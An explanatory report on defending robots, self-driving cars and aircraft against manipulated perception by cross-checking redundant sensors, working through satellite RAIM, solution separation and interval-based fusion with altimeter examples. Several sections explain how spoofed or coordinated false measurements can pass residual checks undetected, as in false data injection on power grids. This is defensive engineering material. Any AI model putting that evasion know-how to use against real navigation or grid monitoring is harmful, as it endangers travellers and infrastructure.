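# Cross-checking redundant sensors as a defence against manipulated perception in robots, vehicles and aircraft

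## How machines sense the world and how sensors are deceived

Cross-checking redundant sensors helps protect a machine from false perception. The machine measures the same thing, such as its own position or the distance to the car ahead, using more than one source and compares the results. If they differ by more than ordinary measurement error, at least one source is wrong. This comparison, called a consistency check, detects broken sensors and sometimes also detects when someone is feeding a sensor false information.

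Most of the machines this report covers are embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world, such as robots, drones and self-driving cars. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, distinguishes the term from robotics. An industrial arm that repeats a fixed movement is a robot, but embodied AI needs learned intelligence that perceives, decides and acts in a loop with its surroundings. Most aircraft do not meet that definition, but this report includes them because they navigate by the same satellite and inertial sensors as the newer machines.

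A bad reading is dangerous in a control loop because the machine acts on it. A photo app that mislabels a picture only produces a wrong label, but a car that does the same may brake needlessly or fail to brake. Feng and colleagues point out that physical dynamics can then enlarge the error before anything corrects it.

### The car

Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, which run in more than ten large cities, use several kinds of sensors. The current set, as announced, has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars, and microphones that pick up sirens (Waymo, 2024).

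A camera records light from the scene. It is the only one of these sensors that can read a sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one. It does not measure distance directly, and it produces a poorer picture in the dark. Raindrops and road grime also degrade the picture, so Waymo fits its cameras with cleaning systems (Waymo, 2026).

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Because it supplies its own light, it can measure shape and distance by day or night, with millimetre precision according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar cannot tell which colour a traffic light is showing, and road spray or a very reflective sign can distort the cloud.

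Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *SoK*, their review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, that radar produces a coarser picture than a camera or lidar.

The remaining sensors measure the car's own position and movement. A satellite navigation receiver (GNSS, the family that includes GPS and Europe's Galileo) calculates its position from the signals of several satellites. It measures nothing about the road, and it can lose the signal. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. A computer can use their readings to track the vehicle's movement when there is no satellite signal, a method known as dead reckoning. Inertial sensors give no absolute position, so the estimate depends on an accurate starting point and gets worse with time. According to Waymo's page about its driving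 system, the car does not rely on satellites alone to find its position on the road, but matches live sensor data against a detailed map that the company made beforehand.

All these data feed learned perception, in which a trained neural network turns raw sensor data into objects, positions or actions. In the design described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Combining data from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. This component breaks the scene into dozens of objects, such as vehicles and traffic cones, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Alongside it, a slower model that Waymo trained with Google's Gemini uses the camera images to handle unusual situations, such as a vehicle on fire next to a lane that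 is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both to produce a path for the car, and a separate layer checks that path against physical limits and traffic law.

That last layer gives limited protection against deception because it tests the plan, and a planned path can obey every rule even when real obstacles are missing from the sensor data. Khan and colleagues describe a general weakness in which perception, planning and control each depend on the previous step being right. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that embodied systems rarely pass on how uncertain a perception was, so a machine may commit to an aggressive movement based on a doubtful reading.

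### The robot arm

A robot arm has few sensors, and increasingly a single large neural network turns their readings into motor commands. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a small real-world test on a pair of AgileX PiPER arms. One camera is mounted above the space between the arms, and there is another on each wrist. The only other sensor input is 14 numbers: six joint angles and a gripper opening for each arm. The joint angles come from encoders, which measure how far a joint has turned.

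Roboticists call a robot's measurement of its own joints and posture proprioception, after the sense by which people know where their limbs are with their eyes shut. Joint encoders measure only the arm, so their readings would be the same whether a cup stood in front of the arm or across the room.

The network that joins these inputs is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes camera images, an instruction in ordinary words and usually the joint readings, and outputs robot movements. It normally produces these movements in "chunks" (25 steps at a time on the PiPER arms), so a single misleading image can affect more than one movement. The approach goes back to RT-2, which its developers trained on ordinary image-and-text data together with recordings of robot movements. *STAR* (2026) traces its development from RT-2 through OpenVLA, the π models and the GR00T series. In November, *Gemini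 Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA to date.

A VLA with joint readings has two sources of information about where its hand is, the camera image and the joint angles, but the network may not compare them. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one VLA with and without the current joint and position readings. They ran them with normal camera images on 45 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 attempts per task. Without the readings, the robot succeeded 54.6% of the time. Five ways of adding them raised this figure by 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points, and only the largest gain, to 57.7%, was clearly more than chance. They also cite work in which robots relied too heavily on the readings, treating a task as finished because the arm had completed the movements, although the camera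 images showed that it had failed. None of these experiments involved an attacker, but they suggest that feeding two inputs into one network is not enough to make it compare them.

### Where deception gets in

Someone who wants to mislead such a machine can work on the signal, on the scene, or on the learned weaknesses of the network.

Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, stresses that the false signal is physically plausible. Its examples include counterfeit satellite signals, radio signals that put nonexistent objects into a radar's data, and sound that throws off a gyroscope. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the sensor gets nothing usable, and the damage can still be severe. In a 2023 experiment cited in the survey, electromagnetic interference disrupted the link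 between an inertial sensor and a flight controller, and the system failed.

Jamming is usually easier to detect than spoofing, because a jammed sensor's data stop or turn to noise. The machine can then rely on its other sensors. A spoofed sensor keeps producing plausible data, so if those data contain no sign of tampering, detecting the attack requires evidence from another source.

Some attacks change the scene rather than interfere with the sensor. The camera accurately records what is in front of it, such as a sign with a sticker on it or an object shaped to confuse the software. Researchers use the term "adversarial input" for a scene, object or signal designed to make a learned model err, and "adversarial patch" for a printed one. Many of these would not confuse a human driver. They work because training rewards any pattern in the data that helps the network predict the right answer,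 and some of those patterns have little to do with what a person would look at. An input can therefore carry a misleading pattern and still look harmless.

Attacks on machine perception usually combine an altered scene with a weakness in the neural network, but either can occur without the other. A cardboard cut-out that passes for an obstacle might fool a person too, so it need not exploit a weakness in the network. Li and colleagues distinguish physical attacks from digital ones, which change the pixel values themselves and need no object on the road. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may even plant a weakness in advance and set it off later with a chosen trigger.

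Khan and colleagues class 41 of the 48 studies they reviewed as attacks on the sensor input, which include both stickers and false signals. Most of the 48 studies tested their attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and most of the lidar and radar attacks assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The studies are therefore better evidence that such attacks are possible than that they are likely on a given street.

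Whether cross-checking can expose a deception depends on the trace it leaves in the sensor data. When someone spoofs a lidar, its data contain an object that the camera image lacks, so comparing the two can expose the attack. A patch on a stop sign is harder to catch because every sensor measures the world correctly and only the network's interpretation is wrong. A second camera records the same patch, and the lidar detects a flat plate on a pole at that spot. Khan and colleagues note that attacks on cameras typically produce errors of meaning, attacks on lidar errors of geometry, and attacks on radar errors of motion. Another sensor can contradict a false distance or speed, but if the camera is the only sensor that can read the sign, nothing else on the car can contradict a false reading of it.

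### Kinds of redundancy

Redundancy, in this context, means having more than one way to learn the same fact. A kitchen clock is enough to show the varieties.

Comparing two sensors of the same type can show that at least one is wrong, but not which, as when the kitchen clock shows three and the hall clock shows ten past. Waymo's cars have two inertial systems that cross-check each other, and Waymo says that either can take over if the other develops a fault. Such a check can detect very small discrepancies because both instruments measure the same quantity in the same way, but this also means they share weaknesses. Two clocks set by the same radio signal will agree on the wrong time if the signal is wrong.

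Daylight is a different type of source from a clock. If the clock shows three in the morning and the sun is out, the clock is wrong, even if other clocks with the same error agree with it. But a glance out of the window will never expose an error of ten minutes. Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) gives examples from San Francisco. When a camera image contains a stop sign that is only a reflection in a shop window, lidar helps to work out that no sign stands there. When steam rises from a utility hole, radar helps to show that the car can drive through it.

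The industry disagrees about how much a car needs this kind of redundancy. Tesla is relying on cameras alone, while Waymo told Axios that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has an interest in the answer, and its comparison was about visibility, not resistance to a deliberate attacker.

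A system can also check a single sensor against a prediction. A kitchen clock that shows noon before someone makes a sandwich and three o'clock afterwards is suspect even without a second clock. A car's computer can likewise use the last known position and speed to predict roughly where the car must be a moment later. Stored maps, such as Waymo's, also supply predictions. These checks can miss errors that build up slowly, as when a clock gains a few seconds every hour, and a map made last month will not show a temporary stop sign put up this morning.

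Detecting deception is difficult because sensors can disagree even when nobody is attacking them, as the steam shows. Feng and colleagues observe that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception, so a gap between two readings is not enough to distinguish an attack from an accident. A designer has to decide how large a gap the machine should tolerate, and an attacker can exploit whatever gap is allowed for rain and reflections.

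Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend adding others. Khan and colleagues found multi-sensor defences in 16 of the 48 studies they examined, and they object that the papers offer no evidence that the combined system would cope with the weakness in question. Whether it would depends on whether the deception makes the sensors disagree in a way that reveals it, which adding sensors does not guarantee. The satellite navigation receiver is the simplest case, because its measurements are all of one kind and it can calculate whether they are consistent with each other. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

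## The agreement test in satellite receivers

Aircraft receivers check satellite signals against one another using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Aviation specialists have known the technique since the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report* from a joint European and American working group. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) dates its use in aircraft navigation to the mid-1990s. It is called "autonomous" because the receiver uses only the signals it already has, without help from the ground.

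*GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, by Pullen and Joerger, defines integrity as the trust that a user can place in a navigation system's output. Integrity concerns rare errors large enough to cause serious harm, whereas accuracy describes the typical error. RAIM's designers wanted to catch broken satellites, such as one with a drifting clock, rather than attackers. The same arithmetic applies to spoofing because a spoofed signal, like a bad clock, can produce a distance that does not fit the others.

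### Three altimeters

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single unknown, such as altitude. Suppose an aircraft has three altimeters, which show 1,000, 1,004 and 1,060 m. Each has a standard deviation of 10 m, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 10 m of the true altitude.

If all three are working, the best estimate of the altitude is their average, 1,021.3 m. A residual is a measurement minus the value that the combined estimate predicts for it. Here the residuals are −21.3, −17.3 and +38.7 m. Dividing each by the ordinary error of 10 m and squaring the result gives 4.6, 3.0 and 15.0, which add up to 22.5.

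A sum of 22.5 is a warning sign only if healthy instruments would rarely produce one that large. If their errors follow a bell curve, the sum follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends on the number of spare measurements. Three readings and one unknown leave two spare measurements, and the sum for healthy altimeters then exceeds 13.8 in only 0.1% of checks. A designer who can accept one false alarm in a thousand checks therefore sets the threshold at 13.8. The sum of 22.5 is above it, so the test raises an alarm. Healthy altimeters would reach 22.5 only about once in 77,000 checks.

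To find the faulty reading, the computer leaves out each reading in turn and repeats the test on the other two. Two readings leave only one spare measurement, which lowers the 0.1% threshold to 10.8.

| Readings kept (m) | Average (m) | Sum of scaled squared residuals | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,004, 1,060 | 1,021.3 | 22.5 | 13.8 | Alarm |
| 1,004, 1,060 | 1,032 | 15.7 | 10.8 | Alarm |
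| 1,000, 1,060 | 1,030 | 18.0 | 10.8 | Alarm |
| 1,000, 1,004 | 1,002 | 0.08 | 10.8 | Agreement |

The altimeters agree only when the third is dropped. This is strong evidence that the third is wrong, because one fault is much more likely than two matching ones. It is not proof, because the other two could both be about 60 m too low.

Two altimeters that disagree show only that at least one of them is wrong. Noticing that some source is wrong is called detection, and identifying which one so that it can be dropped is called exclusion. Exclusion takes one more measurement than detection.

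### From altitude to position

A satellite receiver estimates its distance from each satellite by timing the signal. Its clock is not exact, and the clock's error adds the same amount to every estimated distance, or pseudorange. The receiver therefore has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error.

Near an approximate position, the relationship between these unknowns and the measurements is linear. The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM*, on a Stanford University website, writes it as

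y = Gx + n

Here y lists the measured pseudoranges minus those expected at the approximate position, x lists the corrections to the four unknowns, and n lists the measurement errors. Each row of the matrix G contains the direction of one satellite and a 1 for the clock. For the altimeters, G would be a column of three ones.

The receiver looks for the x that makes the squared residuals as small as possible. This least-squares estimate is

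x̂ = (GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀWy

The matrix W gives more weight to better measurements, and satellites low in the sky usually get less. If the weights are equal and G is a column of ones, the formula reduces to the plain average. The residuals, y − Gx̂, are the differences between the receiver's measurements and those expected at the estimated position.

*GPS EASY Suite II* (Borre, 2009), a tutorial with computer code, describes a receiver that scales the residuals by the expected error, adds their squares and compares the sum with a chi-square threshold, as with the altimeters. The number of spare measurements is now the number of satellites minus four. Borre's example has seven satellites and so three spare measurements, for which a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would put the threshold at 16.3.

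Four satellites give the receiver four equations for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error. Some solution will fit them exactly, so the residuals are zero even if one distance is wrong by a kilometre. With a fifth satellite, the distances can disagree. But if the receiver drops any one of the five, the other four fit exactly, so it cannot tell which satellite was at fault. A sixth satellite makes it possible to exclude the faulty one, and *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* gives the same count.

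A receiver does not always have the extra satellite it needs for the test. In *Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159* (2002), Lee and Van Dyke calculated how often a receiver would have enough satellites at points all over the world, checking every five minutes over a day. With 24 working GPS satellites and the aircraft's barometric altimeter as an additional measurement, detection was available 99.998% of the time for an approach without vertical guidance, and all the time in other phases of flight. Exclusion was much harder to keep available. Without the altimeter, it could be unavailable at one place for more than an hour and a half, even with every satellite working.

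### How geometry can hide an error

The agreement test depends on the satellites' directions as well as their number. A train on a straight track, for example, might have satellites low in the sky ahead of it and behind it. Its receiver has two unknowns, the train's position on the track and the clock error, so three satellites leave one spare measurement.

Suppose two of the satellites are ahead of a train and one is behind, and a fault adds 100 m to the measured distance from the one behind. A train 50 m further along the track, with a clock error worth 50 m, would produce exactly these measurements, so all the residuals are zero even though the calculated position is wrong by 50 m. If the same fault affects a satellite ahead, the measurements from the two satellites ahead differ by 100 m, which no position or clock error can explain. The position is then wrong by only 25 m, and the residuals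 of those two satellites are 50 m each.

Borre describes this relationship with a slope for each satellite, the ratio between the position error its fault causes and the size of the residuals. The slope is about 0.35 for the satellites ahead of the train and infinite for the one behind it. Slopes in real constellations usually lie in between, and a fault in the satellite with the steepest slope can cause the largest position error before it triggers an alarm.

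The receiver uses the slopes to calculate a protection level, a distance from the true position within which its estimate should lie, except with a very small probability. In Borre's version, it takes the satellite with the steepest slope and calculates how large the position error could be if that satellite had a fault just large enough for the test to catch reliably. If the satellites are badly placed, the protection level is large even when every measurement is perfect.

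The protection level can be calculated from just the satellites' directions, their expected errors, and the chosen probabilities of false alarm and missed detection, without any measurements. *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (She, Misovec and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to predict protection levels over a day and around the globe. A small protection level means that the test could detect a large error if there were one.

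Each operation has an alert limit, the largest position error it can tolerate without a warning. For a satellite-guided approach down to 200 feet above the ground, *Advanced RAIM* gives alert limits of 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the pilot cannot use the approach, even if the estimated position is right. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning comes in time. For this approach, it must stay below two in ten million, with six seconds allowed for the warning.

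Conventional RAIM supports less demanding navigation, and its guarantee combines two figures. Lee and Van Dyke put the rate of undetected GPS satellite failures at one in ten thousand per hour. The test must catch 99.9% of position errors beyond the protection level, whichever satellite is at fault, so it can miss one in a thousand. Multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate gives the required one in ten million per hour.

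A lower threshold would catch smaller faults but raise more false alarms, which are also a safety problem because they can interrupt an approach. Blanch and colleagues allow the test four false alarms per million approaches.

### Comparing positions instead of residuals

The residual test adds up all the disagreement between measurements, including disagreement that hardly affects the position. Solution separation, another form of RAIM, measures the effect on position directly. The receiver calculates its position from all satellites, then recalculates it leaving out each possibly faulty satellite in turn. If any of the recalculated positions is too far from the original, the receiver raises an alarm.

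*Advanced RAIM* introduces the idea with two measurements of one quantity, 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their difference divided by √2 is about 7. Healthy measurements would usually give a value between −2 and 2, so at least one is almost certainly faulty. The average is 5, so the residuals are −5 and 5, and the square root of the sum of their squares is also about 7. Leaving out one measurement moves the estimate by 5, which is about 7 times the standard deviation of such a shift. With a single spare measurement, the two forms of RAIM, one using residuals and the other leaving out measurements, are the same test.

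With more measurements, they differ. Leaving out the third altimeter lowers the average by 19.3 m, from 1,021.3 to 1,002 m. Leaving out the first raises it by 10.7 m, and leaving out the second raises it by 8.7 m. If the designer divides the same 0.1% false-alarm rate among the three comparisons, the threshold for each is 14.6 m, so only leaving out the third altimeter triggers the alarm.

This form also makes the protection level easier to see. Suppose that each altimeter has a one in ten thousand chance of being faulty, and the designer accepts an undetected error larger than the protection level once in ten million times. In the worst case that raises no alarm, one faulty altimeter pulls the average of all three 14.6 m away from the average of the two good ones. The good pair's average has a random error with a standard deviation of 7.1 m. The chance that one of the three altimeters is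 faulty is three in ten thousand, so the allowance for this random error must be large enough to be exceeded only once in 3,000 times. That takes 3.4 standard deviations, or 24.1 m. Adding the 14.6 m gives a protection level of about 39 m.

These altimeters would therefore be good enough for an alert limit of 50 m but not 35 m, however well their readings agreed. If each were ten times as likely to be faulty, the protection level would rise to about 43 m.

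For a single possible fault, solution separation gives the lowest integrity risk for a given false-alarm rate, according to *Advanced RAIM*. Blanch and colleagues also keep a chi-square test on the residuals. If the residuals are too large but no position comparison triggers an alarm, something the designers did not foresee has probably happened. The receiver must then not trust its protection level or try to repair the problem by dropping satellites.

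### When the receiver drops the wrong satellite

Excluding a satellite that appears faulty can make the computed position worse. Yang, Knight and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Fault Detection and Exclusion Applied in GNSS Positioning*, took 24 hours of real GPS measurements from Minot, North Dakota, and added an artificial error to one satellite at every time step. The error was one and a half times the smallest fault their test was set up to detect. The standard procedure sometimes missed the error and often identified the wrong satellite as faulty. Over the day, the positions were worse than if the receiver had kept all the satellites, including the faulty one.

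When Yang and colleagues increased the error to four times the smallest detectable fault, exclusion clearly helped. Mistakes are more likely with faults just large enough to cause an alarm, because some satellites affect the residuals in nearly the same way and random error can easily lead the receiver to exclude a healthy one. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of a mistake before excluding a satellite. In their experiment, the estimated chance of picking the faulty satellite had to be at least 80%, and the chance of a wrong exclusion at most 3%. This prevented many of the mistakes but left the receiver without a usable position more often.

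A field trial in the 1990s showed the same problem. Brown and van Diggelen, in *Experiences with RAIM, Altitude Aided RAIM, and FDI*, tested software for the US Coast Guard by adding a growing error to one satellite's measurements while a vehicle drove a fixed route. The software raised the alarm when its estimate of the possible position error reached 10.1 m, above the limit of 10 m. At that moment it identified satellite 11 as the most likely source, although the error was on satellite 3. A few seconds later, when the error had grown, it identified the right satellite. If it had excluded satellite 11 as soon as the alarm went off, it would have discarded a good measurement.

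Brown and van Diggelen concluded that a receiver should warn its user rather than try to exclude a suspect satellite. Their software showed green when the position met the requirement, red when it did not, and yellow when the satellites were too badly placed to tell. A warning alone suits a ship that can stop and wait, but they acknowledge that an aircraft about to land may need a position immediately. Modern designs allow exclusion, but She and colleagues explain that the receiver must divide its permitted integrity risk among all the possible exclusions, which makes the protection levels larger.

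### Several satellite systems at once

The original RAIM used GPS alone. Galileo, China's BeiDou and Russia's GLONASS now give a receiver many more satellites, and the spare measurements should make the check stronger. But more satellites also mean more things that can fail, and the rules for a single system no longer hold. The upgraded method is called Advanced RAIM, as is the chapter *Advanced RAIM*, and much of the upgrade deals with these problems.

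Blanch and colleagues illustrate the problem of simultaneous faults with 20 satellites, each with a one in ten thousand chance of a fault during an approach. Each of the 190 pairs has a one in a hundred million chance of failing together. The total for all pairs is about two in a million, roughly nineteen times the entire integrity risk the receiver is allowed. The receiver therefore has to compute 210 positions, each leaving out either one satellite or one pair. Three or more faults at once are so unlikely that it can set aside a small part of its risk allowance for them instead of checking each combination.

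Each system also keeps its own time, so a receiver that combines GPS and Galileo has five unknowns, including a clock error for each system. A single Galileo satellite therefore adds one measurement and one unknown, and does not contribute to the check.

A whole constellation can also fail, because one ground network controls all its satellites and an error there may reach every one of them. *Advanced RAIM* describes two such faults in GLONASS. In one, adjustments to the reference clock left some satellites on a different time from the rest. An error in the Earth's orientation could affect an entire constellation and shift every user's position consistently, so its measurements would still agree with each other. A receiver can detect such faults by using a second, independent constellation, as in the method Lee (2013) presents in *New Advanced RAIM with Improved Availability for Detecting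 Constellation-wide Faults*.

Advanced RAIM also uses two radio frequencies, which lets the receiver remove most of the delay that the upper atmosphere adds to the signals. Together with the better satellite geometry, this should make the method precise enough for vertical guidance, which conventional RAIM cannot provide.

To check that the software implemented the mathematics correctly, She and colleagues cross-checked six versions of the algorithm that American and European groups had written independently. By the groups' criteria, agreement was "good" for 14 of the 15 pairs of programs and "fair" for the other.

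### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee rests on several assumptions, including a limit on the number of simultaneous faults. Conventional RAIM assumes at most one. Mink (2016), in *Performance of Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM) for Maritime Operations*, found that this assumption no longer holds for a ship using GPS, Galileo and GLONASS together, and so could not draw useful conclusions about the residual test in that setting. Advanced RAIM allows for multiple faults, but the receiver still works from a finite list of fault combinations.

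The test also depends on how likely each fault is. For GPS, *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, counted about three major faults a year. Alonso Alonso's *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* found only two satellite faults in five years of Galileo data, lasting 30 and 10 minutes, a rate well below the one Galileo's operators promise. Advanced RAIM lets ground monitors update such figures and send them to receivers in an integrity support message.

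Records like these make the probabilities credible for broken satellites. They are of little use for spoofing, because an attacker chooses when and where to act, and nobody can estimate the probability of an attack at a given airport tomorrow from the past behaviour of satellite clocks. The test may still catch a false signal, but the promised rate of one undetected error in ten million does not apply to spoofing.

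The bell curve is also an assumption. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors*, point out that real measurement errors include more large values than it predicts. Designers usually use a wider curve to cover these errors, which makes the protection levels larger. An operation may then be unavailable even when the position is good enough.

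Finally, the faults must not match one another. If both measurements in the two-measurement example were wrong by the same amount, their difference would be unchanged and the test would not detect the error. A set of false signals that all fit one false position passes the test for the same reason.

The guarantee does not assume a particular kind of fault. Conventional RAIM compares measurements from a single moment, so Lee and Van Dyke could guarantee the same detection rate for a sudden jump and a slow drift, provided the position error exceeds the protection level. They rejected two methods that also use past measurements, because the same performance could not be guaranteed for faults that the methods' designers had not anticipated. Receivers can use past measurements in other ways, including comparison with inertial sensors, but these require assumptions about how errors develop.

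### RAIM today

Berz (2026), in *Advanced RAIM*, a September presentation to aviation officials in Lima, describes RAIM as an essential part of most air transport operations. Berz, who leads the group drafting the international standards for advanced RAIM, adds that it is not correct to use the old RAIM with the new satellite systems. The first advanced RAIM service, for horizontal navigation, is due around 2026, and one with vertical guidance is due around 2030. When Berz spoke, the certified receivers and the systems to produce the integrity messages were still under development. The horizontal service can start with default fault rates based on the operators' commitments.

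*Advanced RAIM Safety Development for Rail, Maritime and UAVs Sectors* (2025) describes work to adapt the method from aviation to trains, ships and drones. A train or drone in a city receives signals that have bounced off buildings, and several of them may be wrong at once, so aviation's error models cannot be used unchanged.

Liu and Papadimitratos (2024), in *Position-based Rogue Access Point Detection*, compared positions from different subsets of Wi-Fi access points, rather than satellites, to find fake ones that imitate a legitimate network to lure its users. A phone can estimate its position from the strength of nearby Wi-Fi signals, and a fake access point shifts the estimate for every subset that includes it. Liu and Papadimitratos tested the method on recordings from one floor of a shopping mall, with eight access points in range, and altered the data to simulate three kinds of attack.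 The method detected 65% to 97% of the moments under attack, depending on the attack and on the accepted rate of false alarms, which ranged from 1% to 10%.

That is a useful detector, but it falls well short of the 99.9% that conventional RAIM must achieve. Wi-Fi signal strength is a much rougher measure of distance than the timing of a satellite signal, so a false source is harder to distinguish from ordinary error. Liu and Papadimitratos also simulated the attacks behind these figures, altering one access point at a time while the others stayed correct.

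## Errors that agree with each other

When the three altimeters showed 1,000, 1,004 and 1,060 m, the test dropped the third because the other two agreed. Suppose instead that the aircraft really is at 1,060 m, and that someone has made the first two altimeters read about 60 m too low. The readings are the same, so the alarm goes off and the computer again drops the third altimeter, which is now the only correct one. The new estimate of 1,002 m is 58 m too low, whereas the average of all three was 38.7 m too low.

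If all three altimeters are wrong by the same amount, the test raises no alarm. Healthy readings of 996, 1,000 and 1,004 m average 1,000 m, with residuals of −4, 0 and +4 m. Adding 60 m to each raises the average to 1,060 m but leaves the residuals unchanged. The test misses the error because it compares the altimeters only with each other.

### Why the residuals stay the same

The satellite receiver's equation, y = Gx + n, shows which errors have this property. Suppose the error in the measurements equals Gc, where c is any change in the receiver's position and clock error. Then

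y + Gc = G(x + c) + n

The right-hand side is what the receiver would measure if its position and clock error were x + c. The least-squares estimate therefore moves by exactly c, however large c is, and the residuals do not change. For the altimeters, G is a column of ones, so Gc is the same shift in every reading. The 100 m fault in the satellite behind the train also had the form Gc, which is why it left no residuals.

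Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the result for power grids. Grid operators use meter readings to estimate the voltage angles at the network's nodes. They use the same weighted least-squares formula as the satellite receiver, with a matrix H in place of G, and check the residuals against a chi-square threshold. If a set of readings passes this test, it also passes after someone adds an error of the form Hc. Engineers already had methods for handling several related bad readings at once, but Liu and colleagues pointed out that all of these methods relied on the same residual test to detect errors.

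With m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters, one more than the number of spare measurements, can always create an error that the test cannot detect. For three altimeters and one unknown altitude, that means all three.

Far fewer sensors may be enough if the attacker controls the right ones. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, for which the general rule gives more than 800 meters. In most cases, an attacker with 10 meters could put a chosen error into one chosen unknown, and 4 meters at the grid's weakest point were enough to create some undetectable error. Each meter depends on only a few nearby unknowns, so a local error needs to agree with just the meters around it. When the simulated attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, an undetectable error was possible in about 60% of trials on this grid and 10%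 on a grid with 118 nodes.

The attacker must also know the structure of the grid, which power companies usually keep secret. Liu and colleagues consider this secrecy a real but unreliable obstacle, since maps of power lines are available. Civil GPS signals, by contrast, are unencrypted and openly documented, as Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*.

Liu and colleagues used a simplified, linear model of the grid. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found the same problem with the full nonlinear model, where residual tests may miss false readings that are together consistent with the physics of the grid. A more accurate model is therefore not enough to solve the problem, and Xiao and Weng call for defences that do not rely on consistency between measurements.

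In satellite navigation, counterfeit signals can agree with each other by all fitting one false position. RAIM raises no alarm because a receiver at that position would measure the same distances. Liu and Papadimitratos (2024), in *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information*, calculate that a mix of genuine and false signals can also pass the test if it contains no more than three genuine ones, because three measurements cannot determine the receiver's four unknowns.

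Many sets of counterfeit signals do not agree closely with each other. Moazedi, Mosavi and De Andrés (2026), in *An Anti-spoofing Algorithm using a Kalman Filter based ARAIM Algorithm*, extended RAIM to handle several false signals at once and tested it on recorded spoofing data. A version based on residual statistics detected over 79% of the spoofing. They explain that its performance cannot be guaranteed because large errors in several satellites can cancel each other in the residuals.

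### How many wrong sensors are too many

A majority vote is the simplest way to cope with wrong sensors. If at most f sensors are wrong, 2f + 1 sensors in total are enough, because the correct ones always outnumber the wrong ones. Tolerating one wrong sensor takes three sensors, and tolerating two takes five. This assumes that correct sensors give identical values, but real altimeters do not.

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) replaces each reading with an interval that is certain to contain the true value if the sensor is working. Suppose a working altimeter is always within 25 m of the true altitude. Three altimeters reading 1,000, 1,004 and 1,060 m then give intervals of 975 to 1,025 m, 979 to 1,029 m and 1,035 to 1,085 m. If at most one altimeter is wrong, the true altitude lies in at least two of the intervals, so it is between 979 and 1,025 m. The third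 interval does not overlap this range, so the third altimeter is wrong.

In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software to confirm that Marzullo's range contains the correct value if no more than f sensors are wrong. If the first two altimeters are the wrong ones, the range is still 979 to 1,025 m, even though the aircraft is at 1,060 m.

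Marzullo also showed how wide the range can be. If fewer than half the sensors are wrong, the range is no wider than the interval of some sensor, possibly a wrong one. If fewer than a third are wrong, it is no wider than the interval of some correct sensor. The stricter condition matters when a faulty sensor can report too large a margin of error. With three sensors, one such fault can make the range wider than either correct interval, so Marzullo requires a fourth. If failures can always be detected, for example because a failed sensor stops sending readings, one working sensor is enough.

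### Detecting and identifying

Marzullo's method sometimes shows that a sensor is wrong without showing which. If three altimeters, each accurate to within 25 m, read 1,000, 1,030 and 1,060 m, the first and third cannot both be right, because their intervals do not overlap. The middle interval overlaps both, so the method gives a range of 1,005 to 1,055 m. That range overlaps all three intervals, so the method cannot exclude any of the altimeters.

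*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) defines the two kinds of failure for machines whose state changes over time. An attack is undetectable if the machine could produce exactly the same measurements in some other state with no attack. It is unidentifiable if an attack on a different set of components, no larger than the set actually attacked, could have produced the same measurements.

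Identifying the false sensors is harder because two explanations can fit the same readings. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the exact condition for recovering a machine's state, such as its position and speed, when q sensors are false. For every pair of different states, more than 2q sensors must have readings that would differ between the two states at some point during the recording.

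Suppose exactly 2q sensors would read differently in states A and B. If half of them give readings that fit A and the other half give readings that fit B, the machine may be in state A with q false sensors or in state B with q different false sensors, and there is no way to determine which from the readings.

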